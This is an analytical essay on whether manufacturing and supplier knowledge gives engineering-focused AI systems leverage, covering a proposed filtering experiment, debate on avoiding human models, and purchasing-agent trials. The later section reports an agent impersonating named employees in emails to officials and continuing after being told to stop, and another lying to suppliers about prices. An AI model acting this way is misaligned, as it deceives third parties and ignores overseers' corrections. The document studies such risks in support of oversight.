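A general language model could write more realistic parts, but they would carry more information from its training data. That data includes catalogues, so the model will tend to draw a 6.6 mm hole for an M6 bolt. Telling it to avoid standard sizes might not be enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret from its prompt, its harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret. A language model also has no list in its parameters that an auditor could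 check, unlike a generator with a list of five angles.

### An experiment that could settle much of this

Researchers could measure what filtering costs by training otherwise identical design models on different data:

| Training data | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Full archive | Best performance with nothing removed |
| Full archive with random files removed | Effect of simply having less data |
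| Archive stripped to shapes and dimensions | Value of names, notes, tolerances and materials |
| Parts from a readable generator with varied tools | Value of real parts |
| Parts written by a general language model | What a teacher model passes on |

Researchers would have to train every model from scratch, because a general language model has already learned what an M6 bolt is. Each model should start from the same random parameters, as in the grammar study. They would also need to train models of several sizes, since the effects of filtering grew with model size in both medicine and proteins.

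Before filtering the archive, the researchers could add designs for an invented supplier that sells plate 5.37 mm thick and bolts with a 1.62 mm pitch. They would then delete the supplier's name and every direct statement of the pitch, but leave the plate and the drilled holes. No real supplier uses these sizes as standard, so a model that favoured them would almost certainly have learned them from the planted designs.

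Each model would then design parts for real shops whose work was not in the archive. It would attempt every brief twice, once with no information about the shop and once with a page listing the shop's tools and stock. The shops, or good planning software, would assess whether the shop could make each part and at what cost. About 350 designs per model would usually be enough to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 60% one.

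The researchers would also look for supplier knowledge directly. They could ask a model for the lightest plate at least 5.2 mm thick and count how often it chose 5.37 mm. They could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to guess which shop had made a part, although the classifier might find information the model never uses. And they could measure how many extra drawings a stripped model needs to match the full one.

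If the generator-trained model matched the full-archive model when both had the one-page list, the objection to engineering-only AI would fail for that kind of part. If the full-archive model still did better when both had the list, real designs would contain useful information that the list leaves out, such as some of the machinists' tacit knowledge. If the full-archive model did better only when neither had the list, its advantage would be mostly knowledge of tools and stock, which an operator can easily supply. If a small model failed to find the planted sizes, that would be weak evidence that a larger one would also fail.

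Rejected designs would be the hardest data to find, and the researchers would need them to check that the judges were not too lenient. Such designs are usually discarded, but Ballegeer and Benoit point to a study of coating sheet-metal parts whose dataset deliberately kept the parts that could not be coated. If a company kept the rejected designs from a year or two of quotations, along with the machinists' reasons, the experiment would have a much better test set than any archive of finished parts could provide.

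## Whether manufacturing knowledge gives an AI system power to act

A model trained on real designs would probably contain some facts about suppliers even after careful filtering, so it matters how much harm those facts could do. They are worrying mainly if they give the system leverage, meaning the ability to affect the world in ways that go beyond its assigned task.

Knowledge and the power to act don't always go together. A system that has a machine shop's telephone number can't use it to place an order if it can't make calls. A program that reorders bolts whenever a bin runs low spends money, though it contains little more than a part number and a threshold.

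### From a bolt size to a firm's habits

The facts a design system might learn run from the harmless to the more worrying:

| Fact | What a system could do with it | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A standard M12 bolt has a 1.75 mm pitch | Specify a thread that ordinary bolts fit | Someone to make the part |
| The local shop can't mill corners tighter than 3 mm | Get a drawing accepted at the first attempt | Someone to send the drawing to that shop |
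| Four nearby firms can make the bracket | Approach the right firms | An email account or a person to contact them |
| Only one company makes a certain voltage regulator | Avoid the part, or make a product depend on that company | Someone to approve the design |
| A firm moves regular customers up its queue | Work out what to promise in return for an earlier delivery | A way to negotiate, and authority to make promises |

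Knowing the bolt pitch and the corner radius affects only the drawing a system produces. Without that knowledge, the system would design parts that cost more or that the shop rejects, though it could still find the radius with about seven questions to a checker.

When an AI system needs to find a manufacturer, being able to contact firms matters much more than having a list of the capable ones. If 50 of the roughly 5,000 suppliers on Xometry's marketplace could make a particular part, an agent without a list that contacted suppliers in random order would need about 98 attempts on average to find one. A list would save nearly all of those attempts, but an agent with an email account could send 98 enquiries in minutes, and an agent without one couldn't use the list at all.

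The voltage regulator is an exception, because a system could exploit that fact just by putting the part in a design, without contacting anyone.

Predicting how a firm treats its customers requires a model of an institution, not just stored numbers. No other fact in the table requires such a model, so this is the only one close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of AI systems.

### The case for concern

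Knowledge of suppliers makes a plan more likely to work. Suppose a project needs ten suppliers, and an AI system that has to guess picks a suitable one half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If knowledge of suppliers raises its chance of getting each one right to 95%, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Design for manufacturability is meant to provide this kind of improvement, but it would help a harmful plan as much as a useful one.

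A web search or enquiries would improve an AI system's odds of success in much the same way as built-in manufacturing knowledge. Built-in knowledge therefore matters most for a system that can act but can't look anything up, which is an unusual combination. It also reduces the number of failed attempts, which gives people fewer chances to notice a bad plan.

Another argument is that designing is a way of acting, because people build what a drawing specifies. A design system that can't send an email can still cause a factory to make 100,000 brackets. LEAP 71's partners built its first rocket engine with holes and channels that people at the test site questioned.

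Supplier knowledge contributes only part of the danger from a flawed design. A bracket that is too thin fails because of mechanics, which any engineering system has to account for. Knowing the suppliers makes the bad bracket more likely to reach production. The best protection is an independent check of the bracket's strength, which works equally well whether or not the designer knew who would make it.

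The choice of parts can also make customers dependent on particular suppliers. Suppose a product contains five parts with one maker each, and each maker has a 3% chance of a serious interruption in any year. The supply of at least one part will be interrupted in about 14% of years. With two makers for each part, failing independently, the product would lose all supply of a part in only about 0.5% of years. A design system that favoured one company's parts across thousands of products could leave many customers relying on that company, even if the preference came only from its training data.

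Human engineers create this kind of dependence too, and buyers know to look for it. Adding the number of makers for each part to the parts table would help a well-behaved AI system avoid single-source parts, but a badly behaved one could use the same numbers to choose them. The operator could instead keep those numbers in a separate program that rejects designs with too many single-source parts. If the operator also removed company names, the system couldn't tell which companies a product depended on.

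Finally, systems that are harmless alone may not be harmless together, as Drexler warned about his specialists. A design system, a quoting service and a purchasing agent may each be limited, but together they can turn a request into a delivered object. Removing bolt sizes from the design system would hardly affect this, because the purchasing agent could look them up. Controlling the connections between the systems would help more, for instance by having a person release each order.

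### The case against

Most manufacturing knowledge is public, changes slowly and isn't about anyone in particular. Access to the pitch of an M12 bolt gives an AI system no advantage over a person with a handbook. This reasoning applies well to standards and published design guides, but poorly to information about a supplier's queue, its private prices or its position as the only maker of a part. A developer can therefore be less strict about handbooks than about order books.

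Manufacturing data also contains little about how to persuade people or how oversight works. The main exception is design review records, whose approvals, rejections and revision notes could teach a model what reviewers object to. Reviewers' approval would then be weaker evidence that a design is sound. Deleting the notes would help, but a model could still learn from which designs were accepted or rejected. Even so, predicting that an inspector will reject a thin wall takes far less understanding of people than persuading the inspector to accept it.

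The remaining argument is that a system can't act on its knowledge without goals, memory and a channel to act through. A system that turns one brief into one drawing and then resets has very little of any of these. But operators decide how the system is set up, and they have commercial reasons to add all three, since an agent that remembers past jobs and orders its own parts saves people work. The argument therefore supports keeping the system limited, and it stops applying once someone connects the system to a company's purchasing account.

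### Garrabrant and Shah on engineering as safer ground

About two years after the essay on human models, Garrabrant discussed its argument with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought overseers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had much less hope that they could distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them, so he thought it would be easier to rule out thinking about people altogether.

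Shah agreed that developers should steer AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and less on its training method. Garrabrant objected that the training method matters when people judge how a system reasons as well as its results, because their judgements carry information about people. Shah accepted this for physics. Using a number he admitted was made up, he said such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only about 1%.

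They disagreed more about what to do. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to succeed than one based on avoiding human models. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with either plan. He thought their risks were different enough that researchers should study both, and avoiding human models had received much less attention.

Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems improved. A system somewhat smarter than people would struggle to trick them if it had learned little about them. But a far more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on the approach forever.

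Garrabrant's rough idea was that overseers might check whether a model shares information with things people do. Buildable designs, which the discussion mostly left out, complicate this proposal. Any system that draws different plates for different suppliers would fail the check, because its designs necessarily carry information about those suppliers. An audience member proposed discounting whatever follows from physics and other background facts, but the M12 pitch would still count as human information unless the overseers treated conventions as background too. For engineering, it might work better to separate facts about objects from predictions of how people will respond.

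Another online discussion concerned a proposal to train AI only on data that would be equally likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built it. One commenter considered technology, like the game of Go, reasonably safe to teach even to extremely capable systems. The commenter thought developers might also get away with teaching AI about the human economy, but considered politics and social questions too dangerous.

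Another participant pointed out that the human economy fails the octopus test, since the clothing industry would be different if people lived underwater. Even designing a faster processor requires detailed knowledge of today's chip factories and tools. The first commenter conceded that excluding such knowledge might greatly reduce performance, but still wanted experiments to measure the loss. DFM includes knowledge on both sides of the first commenter's boundary, because a bolt size looks like technology and a supplier's price list looks like economics.

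### What purchasing agents have managed

Since 2025, several companies have let AI agents find suppliers and place orders. These agents show what is needed to act besides manufacturing knowledge, but they don't test engineering-only AI because, like current design systems, they run on general language models.

One of the first was Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In a June 2025 review of the first phase, Anthropic listed finding suppliers among the few things Claudius did well. It used web search to find sellers of unusual products that staff requested. The shop still lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

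Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models sourced items reliably and largely stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic had also added a web browser, a record of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic rated such procedures among the most effective changes, but it made so many changes at once that their effects are hard to separate. Claudius had no way to pay, so it had to go to a person for every purchase.

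One gap in Claudius's knowledge did matter. Claudius and its manager, a second AI agent, were ready to fix a price for onions that a member of staff would buy in January. Another member of staff pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958, and the manager cancelled the plan. One comment supplied the missing institutional knowledge, much as one line in a request can supply a bolt size.

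Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop with Anthropic, later gave other agents more authority. One of them, Luna, chose the stock for a store in San Francisco and haggled with suppliers, within a spending cap of about $100,000. People opened bank and email accounts for Luna and continued to approve significant purchases, according to NBC News. A post written in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions suppliers who stopped replying and software tools that didn't work.

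Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona could therefore order supplies, but it did so badly. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

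An Andon Labs employee blamed the excess orders on the model's limited working memory, which did not retain earlier purchases. The business had not recovered by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

In these trials, a lack of knowledge about suppliers rarely limited the agents. Lack of access did, but people could fix that by opening an account. Once they had, the agents struggled mostly with memory, judgement and the physical details of the site. An operator would therefore gain little by keeping supplier knowledge out of an engineering-only system if it also gave the system a web browser.

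The most worrying behaviour involved people rather than products. Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected officials to reply faster to a human. After someone told it to stop, it sent another email under a different employee's name. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. These are only a few incidents, but they all relied on predicting how an official or a supplier would react, which an AI system would not learn from a table of bolts or cutters.

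### Procurement in larger companies

Large companies also use purchasing agents. Walmart has deployed agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). To measure how well such agents bargain, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer was told the likely demand for the product, but both received the formulas for calculating their profits.

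The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Ignoring the cost of delay, they captured 95.4% of the profit the two sides could have made together. But the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

Each agent's instructions also stated how costly delay was for the two sides. These settings explained 90% of the variation in the agents' profit split that was due to factors Liang and Xu varied. Bargaining power in this experiment therefore came mostly from a setting that the agent's owner could change, and the models needed no facts about real suppliers. They did need some ability to bargain, which they had presumably learned from text written by people. An engineering-only system would lack that training.

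Private information can be valuable in procurement. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a carmaker that gave language models thousands of its supplier contracts. The models found price reductions that the contracts promised but the purchasing department had not claimed, saving the company millions of dollars. The facts were in the company's own files, so the models needed access to documents rather than prior knowledge of the car industry.

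In *IndustryLLM* (2026), Alibaba researchers tested the value of knowledge stored in the model itself. They continued training a general model on about 100 billion tokens, including 5 billion from standards and technical archives and 10 billion from purchase records and enquiries. The model learned, for example, that a buyer who types "16674" probably means GB/T 16674, a Chinese standard for bolts. It scored about 3 percentage points higher than a version without the extra training at turning buyers' requests into exact specifications. The starting model already had a lot of industrial knowledge, so a model without that background might have gained far more.

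The researchers still didn't want the model to decide whether a product was suitable. They wrote that "no amount of parametric knowledge can supply a missing certificate", meaning that facts stored in a model cannot replace current evidence about a particular item. Their proposed checker therefore marks each essential requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown, and accepts a product only if all are satisfied.

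Some companies still keep a person in charge of the purchase. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent compares suppliers by price, quality and reliability and drafts orders for a person to review. Other companies have let agents close deals, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies trying to decide how much authority to give agents.

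### From ordering parts to building them

The purchasing trials mostly involved groceries, gifts and standard contracts. There is much less evidence on agents that buy parts for their own designs. Enterprise DNA's *A 16-year-old's Show HN, "Sprocket," claims an agent that autonomously buys hardware* describes one project that was advertised as doing this, but the project's demonstration was reportedly down at launch.

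There is better evidence on agents that operate the machines themselves. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that his company's agents do best in simple businesses, and joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning agents have no software interface for controlling one. In laboratories, robots have begun to give agents a way to control physical equipment.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a laboratory from photographs, equipment model numbers and the instruments' software interfaces. It looks up the product documentation, builds a simulation of the room and practises in it before moving a real robot. It learned to open the drawer of a chemical analyser designed for manual use. In another test, it prepared and measured a plate of light-emitting particles after a person had supplied the starting information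 and approved its plan. In these tests, the agent obtained knowledge of the equipment fairly easily but needed repeated trials to handle it physically.

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned a request for a notch filter, a circuit that blocks one frequency, into a finished device. The agent chose to remove the 60 Hz hum of the American electricity supply. It designed the circuit board and simulated the build, which exposed five defects. It then used a robot arm, a circuit printer and a machine that places components to build and test the board in 2 hours and 39 minutes. The board cut the hum to about 1/340 of its original strength, exceeding the agent's target of 1/100.

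The agent's knowledge of that workshop was stored in text files outside the language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The files recorded each machine's limits, the procedures that had worked and the failures the agent had met. Zhou and colleagues note that they could replace the model and keep the files. An engineering-only system with very little supplier knowledge in its parameters could use the same arrangement. But with those files and control of the machines, it would have far more ability to act than a system that had memorised every bolt size and could only produce drawings.

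A person stood by the robot's emergency stop throughout the run, and the agent could not start until someone had read its plan and typed a sentence agreeing to it. Zhou and colleagues describe that agreement as a safety step for this first stage, and expect the mature system to start work from a stated need alone.
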